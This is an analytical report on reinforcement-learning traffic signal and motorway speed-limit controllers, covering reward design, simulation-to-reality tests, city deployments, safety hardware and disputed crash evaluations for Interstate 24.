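reward = −Σ (delay of each vehicle on the approaches) ÷ 300 seconds

A 30-second delay to each of ten cars lowers the score by one point. Training ran for 5,000 simulated hours, although the scores had levelled off long before that.

Other designers reward short queues, which are easier to measure because a detector can count stopped cars without knowing when each one arrived. The reward is then simply minus the number of vehicles queuing. A third option is pressure, which also takes account of the road ahead. For a movement from one road to another,

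pressure = (vehicles queuing on the road in) − (vehicles queuing on the road out)

and the pressure of a phase is the sum over the movements that it lets through. Suppose ten cars are waiting to go north, but eight are already queuing on the road they want to enter, while five cars are waiting to go east into an empty road. The northbound pressure is 2 and the eastbound pressure is 5. A controller based on queues would favour the northbound cars and might send them into a road with no space for them.

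Pressure can serve as a fixed rule or as a reward. The rule, known as MaxPressure, gives the green to the phase with the highest pressure at every decision and involves no training. A learned controller can instead receive a reward of

reward = −| Σ (queue in − queue out) |

summed over all movements at the intersection. It then learns to keep traffic evenly spread between the roads leading in and the roads leading out.

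### A car on a side street

An invented example shows how a controller trained on a reasonable reward can leave a driver stranded at a red light. A main road carries 0.8 vehicles per second, and when its light turns green after a stop, the queue leaves at 1.0 vehicle per second. One car is waiting on a side street. To let it out, the signal must stop main-road traffic for 15 seconds, including the changeover.

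During the interruption, 0.8 × 15 = 12 vehicles queue on the main road. Once the green returns, the queue shrinks by only 0.2 vehicles per second, because new cars keep joining the back, so it takes another 60 seconds to clear. The queue therefore lasts 75 seconds and has a peak of 12 vehicles. The total delay is the area of that triangle:

½ × 75 × 12 = 450 vehicle-seconds

The car on the side street adds one vehicle-second of queue for every second it waits. A policy that minimises queues gains from letting the car out only if the policy's time horizon is longer than 450 seconds. With a shorter horizon, keeping the car at red scores better. This is still true at the next decision and the one after, because a car that has waited ten minutes adds the same amount to the queue count as one that has just arrived.

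Designers set the horizon through the discount factor, γ, often without thinking of it in seconds. As a rule of thumb, the horizon is about 1 ÷ (1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps for a factor of 0.99. If the signal makes a decision every five seconds, that is 500 seconds, and the car gets its green. If it makes one every two seconds, the horizon is only 200 seconds, and the car has to wait until more cars arrive. Two waiting cars reduce the break-even horizon to 225 seconds, and five reduce it to 90, if they all get through in one green.

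A delay-based reward can work better here. If it counts the total time each vehicle has lost so far, the penalty for a waiting car grows until letting it out becomes worthwhile.

A maximum red time is the more dependable remedy. If a rule outside the policy forces a change once a side-street car has waited 120 seconds, the main road loses 15 seconds of green in roughly every 135, even if another car is always waiting. About 108 main-road vehicles arrive in that time and share the 450 vehicle-seconds of delay, a little over four seconds each. The limit can't be set too low, because the main road needs 60 seconds of green to recover from each interruption. If it regularly got less, its queue would keep growing.

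The signal policy will tend to hold the car for the full 120 seconds, just as the heating policy tends to stay at its minimum temperature. If the timer starts when a detector registers a vehicle, a driver who stops short of the detector loop may never start it. Engineers can avoid this by giving the side street a green at fixed intervals whether or not a vehicle is detected, but this will sometimes stop traffic on the main road when the side street is empty.

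Kwesiga and colleagues observed a mild version of this neglect in one test. Compared with actuated signals, their better policy reduced delay on most movements but slightly increased it for the two left turns from the cross street, which carried only 60 vehicles an hour each. They suggest that a policy that minimises total delay may give less priority to movements with few cars. Minimum green times don't correct this, because they only control how long a green lasts once it has begun.

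Adding fairness to the reward can also go wrong. In *Sim2Signal*, a test suite for learned signals, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) measured unfairness as the largest difference between approaches in the number of vehicles served, counting only approaches where someone was waiting. In complete gridlock no approach serves anyone, so the difference is almost zero, and a gridlocked policy scored better than one that shared the green fairly. The researchers noticed this and added a penalty for waiting time, which is far higher in gridlock.

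### What detectors and rewards leave out

The lane counts include drivers on a quiet side street, but Kwesiga and colleagues' policy has no input for pedestrians, and its reward gives them no weight. Many real crossings have a push button, which registers that someone is waiting but not how many people are.

Stopping traffic for pedestrians also lowers a reward based on vehicle delay. In the side-street example, the delay to the main road grows with the square of the interruption. A person crossing a wide road might need 25 seconds instead of 15, which raises the delay from 450 to 1,250 vehicle-seconds. Even if the reward counted a pedestrian as equal to a car, stopping traffic for one person would be worthwhile only if the policy looked about 21 minutes ahead.

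Cyclists can be left out of a controller's traffic counts where detectors miss bicycles or cameras are set up to count only cars. Buses are easy to detect, but it is hard to value them correctly in the reward. If the reward counts vehicles, a bus with 50 passengers has the same weight as a car with one, so a policy can reduce total vehicle delay while increasing the delay to people.

Many cities have equipment that overrides the normal signal plan when an ambulance approaches. Emergency vehicles take much longer to complete their journeys when the signal controller has no information about their approach. *Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested controllers in a simulation of Hangzhou in which 5 per cent of the vehicles were emergency vehicles. Their journeys averaged 288 seconds under MaxPressure, 286 under an older learned controller, and 216 under the paper's own system, in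 which neighbouring intersections exchange messages about approaching ambulances.

Training may leave out emissions because the simulator can't calculate them. CityFlow, a fast simulator that researchers often use to train traffic-signal controllers, has no emissions model. A policy trained in it can reduce emissions only as a side effect of shorter queues or less waiting.

A controller that considers only its own intersection may move congestion outside the measured area, either by clearing its queues into the next road or by leaving cars stuck further upstream. In the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Simulation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Traffic Signal Control in Toronto, Canada* (2026), RL controllers that took account of congestion several roads upstream cut the total time vehicles spent in a simulated 12-intersection network by about 19 per cent compared with the city's plan.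 Time in visible queues fell from 1,171 hours to 901, and waiting by vehicles that had not yet joined a visible queue fell from 202 hours to 1.8. An evaluation based only on cars at the stop lines would have missed the second improvement, and would also miss any increase in that waiting.

Near-crashes are the hardest omission to repair in simulation. SUMO, the simulator in which Kwesiga and colleagues trained their policy, turns would-be crashes at junctions into emergency stops, so counting collisions there reveals almost nothing. Al Rafi and colleagues count near-crashes instead, using

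time to collision = distance to the vehicle ahead ÷ closing speed

and record a conflict if the result falls below 1.5 seconds. A car 12 metres behind another and closing at 9 metres per second would count, at 1.3 seconds. The measure covers only rear-end conflicts. It does not cover a turning car and an oncoming one, or a car and a pedestrian on a crossing, so a policy could do well on this "safety" objective while making those conflicts more frequent.

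### When conditions differ from training

Sim2Signal, published in September 2026, is the most systematic study so far of how learned signal controllers perform in conditions they were not trained for. Al Rafi and colleagues trained policies in CityFlow, then ran them in SUMO, which stood in for the real world. They used ten road networks, with 1 to 16 signals each, built from places in Tempe and Bullhead City, Arizona; Cologne and Ingolstadt, Germany; and Hangzhou, China.

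The researchers first adjusted the two simulators so that average travel times differed by at most about 19 seconds. They then introduced one mismatch at a time, in 33 settings that cover the four gaps Liu and colleagues describe: observation, action, transition and reward. Finally, they tested 18 methods for reducing the damage, using two kinds of learned controller, one based on pressure.

Delays in carrying out commands did the most harm. Many real signals display a countdown before they change, so a command takes effect only after the countdown ends. The policies made a decision every 10 seconds, and the test delayed their commands by 20 to 60 seconds. The queue could have changed completely by the time its green light began.

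The delay before a command takes effect was also one of the easiest problems to fix. Two methods predict the traffic at the end of the delay and choose the phase to suit it. Each removed most of the damage, even though it assumed a 20-second delay and the real one was up to three times as long. Training controllers with the delay but without the prediction helped much less. Restrictions on the order of phases, which real signal plans impose and simulators often ignore, did less harm, most of which could also be undone.

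Results were more erratic with imperfect sensors. The table shows average travel times for two single intersections after the researchers added random errors to the vehicle counts.

| Controller | Bullhead City | Cologne |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, with no correction | 1,107 s | 56 s |
| Learned, with the best correction method | 130 s | 56 s |
| MaxPressure rule | 130 s | 68 s |
| Fixed-time plan | 183 s | 114 s |

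In Cologne, the learned controller coped easily with noisy counts and outperformed both the fixed timetable and MaxPressure. In Bullhead City, the same errors made its average travel time six times as long as under the fixed timetable, and only 419 vehicles completed their trips in an hour, compared with about 1,370 after correction. MaxPressure also received noisy counts and handled them well, so noise alone doesn't explain the learned controller's poor result. Bullhead City's network was more congested, and congested networks generally lost the most performance.

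No correction method worked everywhere for sensor errors or changes in driving behaviour. Domain randomisation, a common remedy, rescued the Bullhead City controller, but at a lightly used intersection in Ingolstadt under mild sensor noise, travel time rose by 78 seconds with it, compared with 9 seconds without it. When detectors failed completely, even the best method sometimes did worse than no correction. Methods that estimated the missing information, such as the true count behind a noisy reading, tended to do better than those that trained the policy to ignore the difference.

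To study the reward gap, the researchers trained policies on their usual rewards and then judged them by a different objective that gave more weight to efficiency, emissions, safety or fairness. No existing method addressed this situation, so they assembled three. One did better than leaving the policy unchanged, and the other two did worse.

The successful method, reward inference, runs short-lived policies that each pursue a single goal, records their scores on the true objective, works out the weights from those scores, and retrains the policy with them. Part of its advantage comes from keeping the original policy as an option and returning to it if nothing scores better. Someone must measure the true objective after each trial, so a city that doesn't count near-crashes could not use the method to make its signals safer. Even with those counts, a city would first have to run several single-goal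 policies on real traffic.

These results have limits that matter for deployment. A second simulator stood in for the real world, so the tests would not reveal problems that both simulators share. The tests included no pedestrians, and most comparisons rest on one training run for each combination. The researchers also introduced the gaps separately, except for some combined sensor faults, whereas a real intersection can have a faulty detector, a delayed command and snow at the same time.

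Kwesiga and colleagues studied a more ordinary change, a shift in where drivers want to go. They trained one policy on a single pattern of journeys and another on three patterns, and compared both with actuated signals whose timings they optimised for each test. On the pattern used to train both policies, average delay was 11 to 32 per cent lower than with actuated signals, depending on the traffic movement.

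On a very different traffic pattern, the policy trained on one pattern did worse than actuated signals for eastbound traffic, which included some of the heaviest flows. The policy trained on three patterns still did better on most movements. Varied training therefore seems worthwhile, especially since it only slightly reduced performance on the familiar pattern. But the test was easier for the second policy because the new pattern was closer to one it had trained on. On the researchers' scale, where 0 means identical, the new pattern was 0.35 away from the nearest of the second policy's training patterns and 0.60 away from the first policy's only one. The simulation also used perfect vehicle counts and had no right turns or pedestrians.

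Zou and colleagues trained five older learned controllers on an artificial grid and tested them on traffic data from Jinan and Hangzhou. On the first Jinan dataset, all five had longer average travel times than the MaxPressure rule, and two were more than ten seconds slower than fixed-time signals. Learned controllers did better when they trained on the network where they would run, which suggests that a city can't expect the published gains from a policy trained elsewhere.

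### AI signals on real streets

Zou and colleagues say that learned signal controllers are rarely used in the field. Several cities have recently installed signals that they or their suppliers call AI, but the public descriptions often omit how the software makes decisions. The table covers four deployments.

| Location | Known to use RL? | Who measured the result? | Published figures for safety or pedestrian delay? |
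|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed Chinese city, 10 intersections | Yes | The developers | None in the main results |
| San Anselmo, California, first intersection | No; described as live simulation | The supplier | None |
| Haidian district, Beijing, 19 intersections | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| Chaoyang district, Beijing, 62 intersections | Not stated | Not stated | None |

The confirmed RL site uses Traffic-R1, a small language model that reads a written description of the traffic, writes its reasoning and selects a signal phase. In the first stage of training, the model received a reward for choosing the same phase as human traffic experts in about 3,000 situations. In the second, it controlled a simulated grid of 16 intersections, with a reward based on average queue length and waiting time.

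The ten intersections serve more than 55,000 drivers a day. Over a six-week comparison, the average queue was 9.3 per cent shorter under the system than under manual control, and the longest queue was 4.4 per cent shorter. Staff time fell from over two hours to a little over half an hour. The comparison shows that the system can relieve staff, but not whether it beats a well-tuned actuated signal. In simulation, its average travel time was 1.5 to 7.3 per cent better than that of the simple MaxPressure rule. Some of the researchers work for PCITECH, a technology company.

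Using a language model adds an unusual risk, because it may misread a situation or invent a detail. In a simulated test of 200 incidents, such as accidents and people running into the road, the model chose the same action as the traffic managers 85 per cent of the time. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that traffic agencies' restrictions prevented them from studying such errors on a large scale or collecting drivers' reactions.

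San Anselmo installed its system in August 2025 at the Hub, the busiest intersection in Marin County. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026), cameras track cars, buses, bicycles and pedestrians. The software simulates the next moments of traffic up to ten times a second and selects the best timing from a list of allowed plans. This is closer to model predictive control than to a learned policy, because the software searches for the best timing live. The supplier may have used RL somewhere in the system, but the description doesn't mention it.

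The department reports that time spent in traffic fell by about 30 per cent. Its record cites a television news report, Ramos (2025), *San Anselmo using AI-controlled traffic lights at busy intersection*, so it is not a separate evaluation. Governing's *Can Artificial Intelligence Fix Small-Town Traffic?* attributes an initial estimate of over 30 per cent at peak hours to Roundabout Technologies, which makes the system. The town's assistant public works director called the data imperfect and said the town was repeating its traffic study to get a fair comparison. Officials also put the saving at just over 90 hours a day for 65,000 vehicles, or about five seconds per vehicle.

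Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) reports that software in Haidian generates about 200 timing plans within 50 seconds and can extend a green light by 1 to 15 seconds during congestion. At 13 of the 19 intersections, average speed rose by about 21 per cent and a congestion index fell by about 19 per cent. The newspaper contrasts the system with signals on fixed timings. An official told the newspaper that the system also tracks pedestrians, but this doesn't necessarily mean that it gives any weight to how long they wait.

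The larger project in Chaoyang uses five cooperating software agents that diagnose congestion, propose new timings and carry them out. Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026) reports that average delay at the main intersections fell by at least 15 per cent. Outside peak hours, a driver making the round trip along Chaoyang Road, which passes 58 signals, stopped seven or eight times instead of eighteen or nineteen. A run of greens along a main road could mean longer waits on the streets that cross it, but the article gives no figures for those streets.

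Evaluators can measure side-street delay directly. TAMC's *State Route 68 Corridor Operations Evaluation*, an assessment of adaptive signals by the transport agency for Monterey County in California, covers it separately from travel times on the main route. Results for AI signals would be much more informative if they included side-street delay, pedestrian waiting times, and crashes or near-crashes over a period long enough to reveal a change.

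### Inside the signal cabinet

A local signal controller in a roadside cabinet usually sits between the policy and the lamps. It enforces rules that are older than RL and don't depend on it. If the policy outputs a change that the rules forbid, the controller can ignore it and keep the current phase, as it does in Al Rafi and colleagues' tests.

The minimum green time prevents a signal from turning green for only a second or two. Where pedestrians cross during the same phase, it also has to give them time to reach the other side. The signal then turns yellow, usually followed by a short period when every direction is red. These clearance times give vehicles already in the intersection time to leave. Zou and colleagues' simulations used typical values of 15 seconds of green, 3 of yellow and 2 of red.

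The conflict monitor is a separate device that checks the electricity going to the lamps. Technicians program it with a list of the signals that may be green together. If a software error, short circuit or damaged cable sends power to two conflicting greens, the monitor cuts the controller off from the lamps and sets the intersection to flash. The intersection normally keeps flashing until a technician resets it. Newer American cabinets have an expanded version, called a malfunction management unit, that also checks for faults such as a signal with no working red lamp.

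Because of these protections, a badly trained signal policy is unlikely to send two streams of cars into each other. The monitor does not depend on traffic detectors, the neural network or a connection to a control centre, so it keeps working if any of them fails. However, without data from the detectors, it cannot detect a queue. A side street can stay red for an hour, a line of cars can block the previous intersection, and a bus can miss several greens in a row without two conflicting lights being on together.

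Some of these losses can become safety problems. Pedestrians who have waited too long may cross against the light. Every phase change makes some drivers brake, so a policy that switches as often as the minimum green allows may cause more rear-end near-crashes. The monitor classifies both situations as normal operation.

Bad detector data can produce the same harms. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of 2,263 motorway detectors in which a quarter reported no data and the rest were missing an average of 29 per cent of their measurements. A common fault is a detector that always reports zero, which makes a full lane look empty. Falsified data could mislead a controller in a similar way. The cabinet would still prevent conflicting greens, but not long or unfair waits. Sim2Signal tested only accidental faults, so its results don't show how well learned controllers would resist deliberate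 deception.

Beijing News's commentary on the Chaoyang project, *“AI交警”上岗，提升通行效率也是治堵良策* (2026), calls for a plan that lets staff take over and quickly restore conventional control after an equipment fault, severe weather or a network failure. The simplest backup is a fixed-time plan, which uses no detectors and so can't respond to a false reading. In the Bullhead City test, switching to a fixed-time plan would have cut the average journey from more than 18 minutes to about three. To switch in time, the city would need an alarm based on something other than the faulty detectors, such as journey times from vehicles or calls from drivers stuck at a red light.

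## Motorway speed limits on Interstate 24

On 8 March 2024, a learned controller began setting the speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, the road where the CIRCLES team had tested its hundred cars. A group at Vanderbilt University developed the controller and published its reward function, guards and code, so outsiders can check much more about it than about most AI traffic signals.

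The limits appear on 67 overhead gantries about half a mile apart, 34 westbound towards Nashville and 33 eastbound. Every 30 seconds the controller sets each gantry to 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles per hour (mph). The limits are meant to warn drivers of slow traffic ahead, so that fewer run into the back of a queue. A rule-based system had set the limits since June 2023. It showed a limit close to the slowest speed measured a short way ahead, and added 10 mph at each gantry further back.

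### Inputs and reward

Sixty roadside radar units measure the traffic. For each gantry, the policy receives five numbers: the speed and occupancy at a nearby radar unit, the same two readings for the next gantry upstream (where the traffic comes from), and the limit just chosen for the next gantry downstream. Occupancy is the share of time that a vehicle is in front of the sensor, which indicates how tightly packed the traffic is. All the gantries use the same policy, which sets their limits one at a time, starting at the downstream end, so that each choice can take account of the one ahead.

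Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues (2023), in *MARVEL*, give the reward for each gantry:

reward = 0.2 × (adaptability) + 0.3 × (safety) + 0.5 × (mobility)

- Adaptability is −10 if traffic is moving at 35 mph or less and the sign shows anything other than 30. Otherwise it is zero.
- Safety gives a bonus when limits step down smoothly towards a queue. If a sign's limit is more than 10 mph above the next one downstream, it subtracts two points for every 10 mph of difference.
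- Mobility rises from 0 to 1 with the measured speed of the traffic and reaches 1 at 70 mph.

Mobility has the largest weight of the three reward terms, but the terms are on different scales. Speeding traffic up from 30 to 70 mph adds only 0.34 points to the reward. Showing 40 above crawling traffic subtracts 2 points, and showing 70 just before a sign that shows 40 subtracts 1.8. Recognising congestion and avoiding large drops between neighbouring signs therefore affect the reward much more than making traffic faster.

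The safety term in the reward compares the speed limits on two signs, so the policy can get the maximum score on it even if no driver slows down. None of the reward terms measures crashes or hard braking. The safety term is a proxy for safety, and only crash records from the real road can show whether it is a good one.

### A seven-mile training road

The team trained the policy on a simulated seven-mile stretch of the westbound road with eight gantries, where a busy slip road caused a queue. Each run lasted two hours, with heavy traffic in the first hour and half as much in the second. The researchers expected few drivers to obey the signs, so they assumed 5 per cent would. The limits still affect more drivers than that, because a car that slows down also slows those behind it.

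The team had little choice but to start in a simulator. Supply problems delayed the signs and radar until June 2023, leaving no field data to train on, according to the state transport department's evaluation, *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (Castro and Barbour, 2025). The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Validate Field Devices and Data Streams Before Initiating Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support* (2026) advises starting to build such a model only once the field equipment works.

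The researchers then tested the policy on a simulated 17-mile road with 34 gantries. The table shows the longest queue as a multiple of the longest queue with no speed control.

| Drivers who obey the limits | Rule-based system | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (two bottlenecks) | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 50% (one bottleneck) | 5.8 | 2.4 |
| 100% (one bottleneck) | 7.4 | 4.1 |

Both systems more than halved the variation in speed between neighbouring sensors, which was the researchers' measure of safety, but both made queues longer than leaving the limit at 70 did. The paper's headline result is that the learned controller improved mobility by 58.6 per cent compared with the rule-based system, a figure that matches the test in which half the drivers obeyed the limits. When only 5 per cent obeyed, as assumed in training, the learned controller's longest queue was just 14 per cent shorter than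 the rule-based system's.

### From the policy's choice to the sign

A chosen limit goes through one mask and three safety guards before it reaches drivers. These examples apply the published formulas to invented traffic conditions.

| Rule | Situation | Policy's choice | Sign shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-down mask | Next sign downstream shows 40 | 60 and 70 are unavailable | 30, 40 or 50 |
| Speed matching, low end | Traffic at 43 mph; next sign shows 60 | 30 | 50 |
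| Speed matching, high end | Dense traffic at 43 mph; next sign shows 60 | 70 | 50 |
| Local maximum | Legal maximum is 55 | 70 | 55 |
| Isolated high limit | Sign before shows 30, sign after shows 50 | 60 | 50 |

A national rule caps the drop in speed limit from one sign to the next at 10 mph, and the step-down mask enforces this. A driver approaching a queue might see 60, 50, 40 and then 30. Limits can rise by any amount as traffic leaves the queue.

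Speed matching rounds the measured speed up to the next multiple of 10. The traffic centre requires this so that staff can explain the limits to drivers. In the low-end example, the guard raises the limit. If the policy had learned to slow traffic early to dissolve a wave of braking, this guard would often prevent it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement rules out such designs.

The speed-matching guard acts only when the policy chooses 30 or 70 mph. If the policy chose 60 mph for a sign above traffic moving at 20 mph, the guard would leave it unchanged as long as the next sign showed 50 mph or more. The reward does discourage that choice.

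The local maximum guard lowers any speed limit that exceeds the legal maximum or an operator's cap. In the published sequence, it runs after the step-down mask, so if an operator caps one sign at 50, the sign before it could still show 70 unless the traffic centre's final check catches the drop.

The last guard removes a high limit between two lower ones, because it would encourage drivers to speed up for half a mile and then brake. The two papers on the deployment give different formulas for this guard. In the main paper, the middle sign takes the higher of its neighbours' limits, which is 50 in the example. In the earlier paper, *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), it takes the lower limit, which is 30.

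The policy and the speed-matching guard both rely on the radar. If a faulty unit reports 65 mph beside a stationary queue, the policy will probably choose a limit of 70, and speed matching will round 65 up to 70 and leave that limit unchanged. Drivers would lose their warning, although they would still see the brake lights ahead.

### Testing before release

From 1 January to 8 March 2024, the policy ran in an open-loop test on live radar data. On 8 January, a crash blocked the right shoulder at about 9:10 a.m. The policy lowered the limits behind the crash, although its training had included only the regular queue at a slip road.

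Each new version of the software goes through about a month of such testing at Vanderbilt, where staff watch how it responds to live traffic. Staff then run acceptance tests, connecting the software to the traffic centre's system and working through a checklist of responses before installing it on the road. A copy of the live system runs alongside it so that engineers can spot problems quickly. By December 2024 the team had taken 16 releases through this process.

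The researchers also compared the simulator with reality, using 1,000 observations from each of ten simulated runs and ten real rush hours. The real rush hours differed from one another, but the gap between simulated and real traffic was larger. The sensors also now reported every 30 seconds instead of every minute. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the policy was robust to these differences because the guards rarely had to correct it. That is weak evidence, since a speed limit can satisfy every guard and still be a poor warning.

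### The policy acts unmodified "98 per cent" of the time

In the main paper, Zhang and colleagues report that the policy controls the signs up to 98 per cent of the time without intervention from the guards. This figure excludes gantries where the legal maximum is below 70 mph. Gigax's anniversary announcement, *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*, restates it as "98% effectiveness".

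| Policy's choice reached the sign unchanged | All gantries | Without lower-maximum gantries |
|---|---|---|
| Westbound, all day | 81.3% | 98.4% |
| Westbound, peak | 78.4% | 93.0% |
| Eastbound, all day | 87.4% | 97.6% |
| Eastbound, peak | 84.4% | 86.5% |

Across all gantries, the guards changed about 5.3 million of the 34 million decisions made in the first six months. Most of these changes were harmless. The team trained a single policy for a road with a 70 mph maximum, so the policy chooses 70 in light traffic even where the law allows only 55 or 65, and the guard corrects it. Leaving out the gantries with these lower maximums is reasonable if the aim is to measure how often the policy misjudges traffic.

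The all-day average is a bigger problem. For much of the night the correct limit is 70 mph on nearly every sign, so a controller that always displayed 70 would need no correction then. The eastbound peak is a harder test, and the guards changed 13.5 per cent of decisions during it, even with the exclusion. Speed matching accounted for most of those changes. According to the 2024 paper, the policy needs these corrections mainly inside congestion and where traffic is leaving it.

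The percentages also describe the policy after masking, so choices the mask ruled out don't count as interventions. In simulation, the unmasked policy broke the step-down rule at most about twice in an average three-hour run. The researchers have not published a figure for the real road.

### Warnings judged by radar and by camera

To test the warnings, Zhang and colleagues sent imaginary cars through maps of measured traffic speed. A car needs a warning if it will drop below 30 mph before the next gantry, and the warning succeeds if the sign shows 30 as the car passes. A warning is false if the sign shows 30 but the car stays above 40 mph. The test covered 15 weekday mornings in June 2024 and seven westbound gantries on the stretch monitored by the cameras from the hundred-car test.

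| Controller | Data the controller used | Data used to judge it | Successful warnings | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Radar | Radar | 98.0% | 8.0% |
| Learned | Radar | Cameras | 88.6% | 1.6% |
| Rule-based | Radar | Cameras | 74.4% | 1.7% |
| Learned | Cameras, average of all lanes | Cameras | 94.0% | 0.8% |
| Learned | Cameras, separate limit for each lane | Cameras | 96.1% | 1.6% |

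The first two rows cover the same signs on the same mornings. The controller missed one necessary warning in 50 according to its own radar, but about one in nine according to the cameras.

The radar feed combines all lanes and averages the readings over 90 seconds, which hides short waves of braking. If traffic passes a radar unit at 50 mph for a minute and then at 20 mph for half a minute, with equal numbers of cars in each 30 seconds, the average is 40 mph. That average gives the controller no reason to show 30 mph, and a judge using it finds that no warning was needed, even though the cameras record cars slowing to 20 mph without a warning.

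False warnings, by contrast, fell from 8.0 per cent to 1.6 per cent, because some warnings that looked unnecessary on radar came before slow traffic that only the cameras detected. An agency that relied on the radar figures might have made the controller more reluctant to show 30, even though the controller's larger weakness was failing to warn of slow traffic.

The comparison with the rule-based system is fairer, because both systems were judged against camera data. The rate of missed warnings was 25.6 per cent for the rule-based system and 11.4 per cent for the learned controller. The rule-based system ran only open-loop during this test, so the result shows which system matched the traffic better, but not which one made drivers behave more safely. Giving the learned controller camera data raised its success rate by a further 5.4 percentage points with no change to its policy.

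The researchers also measured how quickly each system reacted to unexpected congestion, such as the queue behind a crash. The learned controller took less than a minute on average to lower a limit, compared with 2.15 minutes for the rule-based system. The traffic centre's records began more than nine minutes after the congestion did. Some staff started using unusual speed limits as a sign that something had happened. The researchers identified the start of each event from radar data, so these times leave out any delay before the congestion became visible on radar.

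### Did crashes fall?

The best-known safety figures for the system come from comparing the year before the signs went live in June 2023 with the year after. Zhang and colleagues counted crashes that caused visible congestion and appeared in the traffic centre's records. They treated the limits as active when a sign showed less than its maximum. For the earlier year, they ran old radar data through the algorithm to work out when the limits would have been active. A secondary crash is one that results from the disruption after an earlier crash.

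| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits active | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Limits inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Both together | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

The paper's abstract reports a 26 per cent reduction in the crash rate, which is not in its table of results. The figure may come from adding the 14 per cent fall to the 12 per cent rise, but that sum is the gap between two trends. The total number of crashes hardly changed while traffic grew by 6.6 per cent, so crashes per vehicle fell by about 5 per cent.

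There is a case for comparing the two trends. If crashes in active periods had also risen by 12 per cent, there would have been about 20.7 a month, and the actual figure is 24 per cent below that. This comparison assumes that crashes in free-flowing and congested traffic would have followed the same trend without the signs, and that the researchers could sort crashes into the two groups equally well in both years. The radar was upgraded between those years, and the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploy system-wide data integration and conduct a data quality assessment to support* (2026) warns that the old units did not fully capture traffic conditions before the launch. Crashes in active periods fell by 2.6 a month while the others rose by 2.9, and a change in sorting would produce the same pattern.

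Even a real reduction in crashes would be weak evidence about RL, because the rule-based system ran the signs for about 262 days of the "after" year and the learned controller for about 104. Zhang and colleagues combined the two periods to get a larger sample and avoid seasonal effects, and they describe the results as preliminary. To isolate the effect of the learned policy, the state could alternate the two systems by week and compare crashes, although it might need years of data to detect a modest difference.

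### The official evaluations

In July 2026 the U.S. Department of Transportation published summaries of two evaluations of the road completed in 2025. One is Castro and Barbour's report for the state. The other is Gu and Han's *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies* (2025), from a University of Tennessee team. The two evaluations give very different estimates of the benefits.

| | Castro and Barbour | Gu and Han |
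|---|---|---|
| "After" period | June 2023 to December 2024 | July 2023 to June 2025 |
| Share of it under the learned controller | About 53% | About 66% |
| Rear-end crashes | Down 10% on earlier years | 14% below a forecast |
| Travel | Little change in travel times, 8% more traffic | Total delay up 36% in the first year |
| Return on each dollar | $4.98 | $1.13 |
| Basis for the return | Crashes and delay, 15 years | Crashes only, 10 years |

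Most of the disagreement over value comes from delay. Castro and Barbour counted time savings as a benefit. Gu and Han found that delay had increased, so they counted no benefit from it, but they did not count it as a cost either. They also found that after the signs went live, congestion began 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasted 30 to 60 minutes longer. They suggest cautious speed limits as a likely cause. That would fit the simulations, in which both controllers lengthened queues. But traffic also grew, and westbound journeys had already been getting about three minutes longer each year. In the second year with the signs, the average westbound journey became about a minute shorter.

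Gu and Han's crash analysis is the stronger of the two because it has a comparison group. They used three other motorway sections around Nashville to forecast how many crashes Interstate 24 would have had without the signs. Recorded crashes of all severities were about 6 per cent below the forecast. Rear-end crashes fell further, which is encouraging because those are the crashes that a warning of slow traffic should prevent.

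The report also contains errors that affect its conclusions. It gives an 18.1 per cent reduction in suspected serious-injury crashes, but its table shows an increase, with 34 such crashes against a forecast of 29.3. A count of 24 would produce the stated reduction, so the 34 is probably a misprint. If 34 is correct, the return falls from $1.13 to about $0.75 and the project loses money. The report's summary of secondary crashes says their share fell from 7.72 to 6.61 per cent, but both figures are from years before the signs went live. The share fell from 7.2 per cent over the two years before the signs went live to 5.7 per cent over the two years after, a slightly larger drop.

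Raw crash totals fall from 2,750 to 2,330 in the report's table for the crash forecast but rise from 2,970 to 3,046 in its table of secondary crashes. Gu and Han say that Tennessee keeps crash data in several databases and that the differences between them are not fully understood.

Two U.S. Department of Transportation summaries added to the confusion. *Signal System Upgrades at Intersections on Tennessee’s I-24 Smart Corridor Reduced Overall* (2026) gives 18.1 per cent as the fall in all crashes, but that figure was for suspected serious injuries. *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) credits the AI system with the 14 per cent reduction. That number came from the Vanderbilt researchers' mixed year and reached the summary through the state's report, so its appearance in three places is not independent confirmation.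 By the state's own count, primary crashes fell 7 per cent, from 1,811 a year to 1,679.

It is also unclear what "the AI system" refers to in each evaluation. The speed-limit controller is part of wider traffic-management software called the AI-DSS. The federal summary dates the first launch of the AI-DSS to September 2023, almost six months before the learned policy took over. Gu and Han date the launch to late summer 2025 and say they did not evaluate the AI-DSS, although by the Vanderbilt dates the learned policy controlled the signs for most of their "after" period. Their results therefore apply to the signs as a whole, whichever algorithm was running.

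Neither team was fully independent. Daniel Work, one of the Vanderbilt researchers who developed the AI, is also listed as an author of the state's evaluation. The engineering firm Stantec both managed and evaluated the project. Gu and Han had state funding and limited access to the system. Castro and Barbour acknowledge that it was hard to tell which of several road improvements had caused a change. Because of problems with the data, they also dropped some planned measures, including how evenly traffic moved. The signs are supposed to prevent crashes mainly by making traffic move more evenly.

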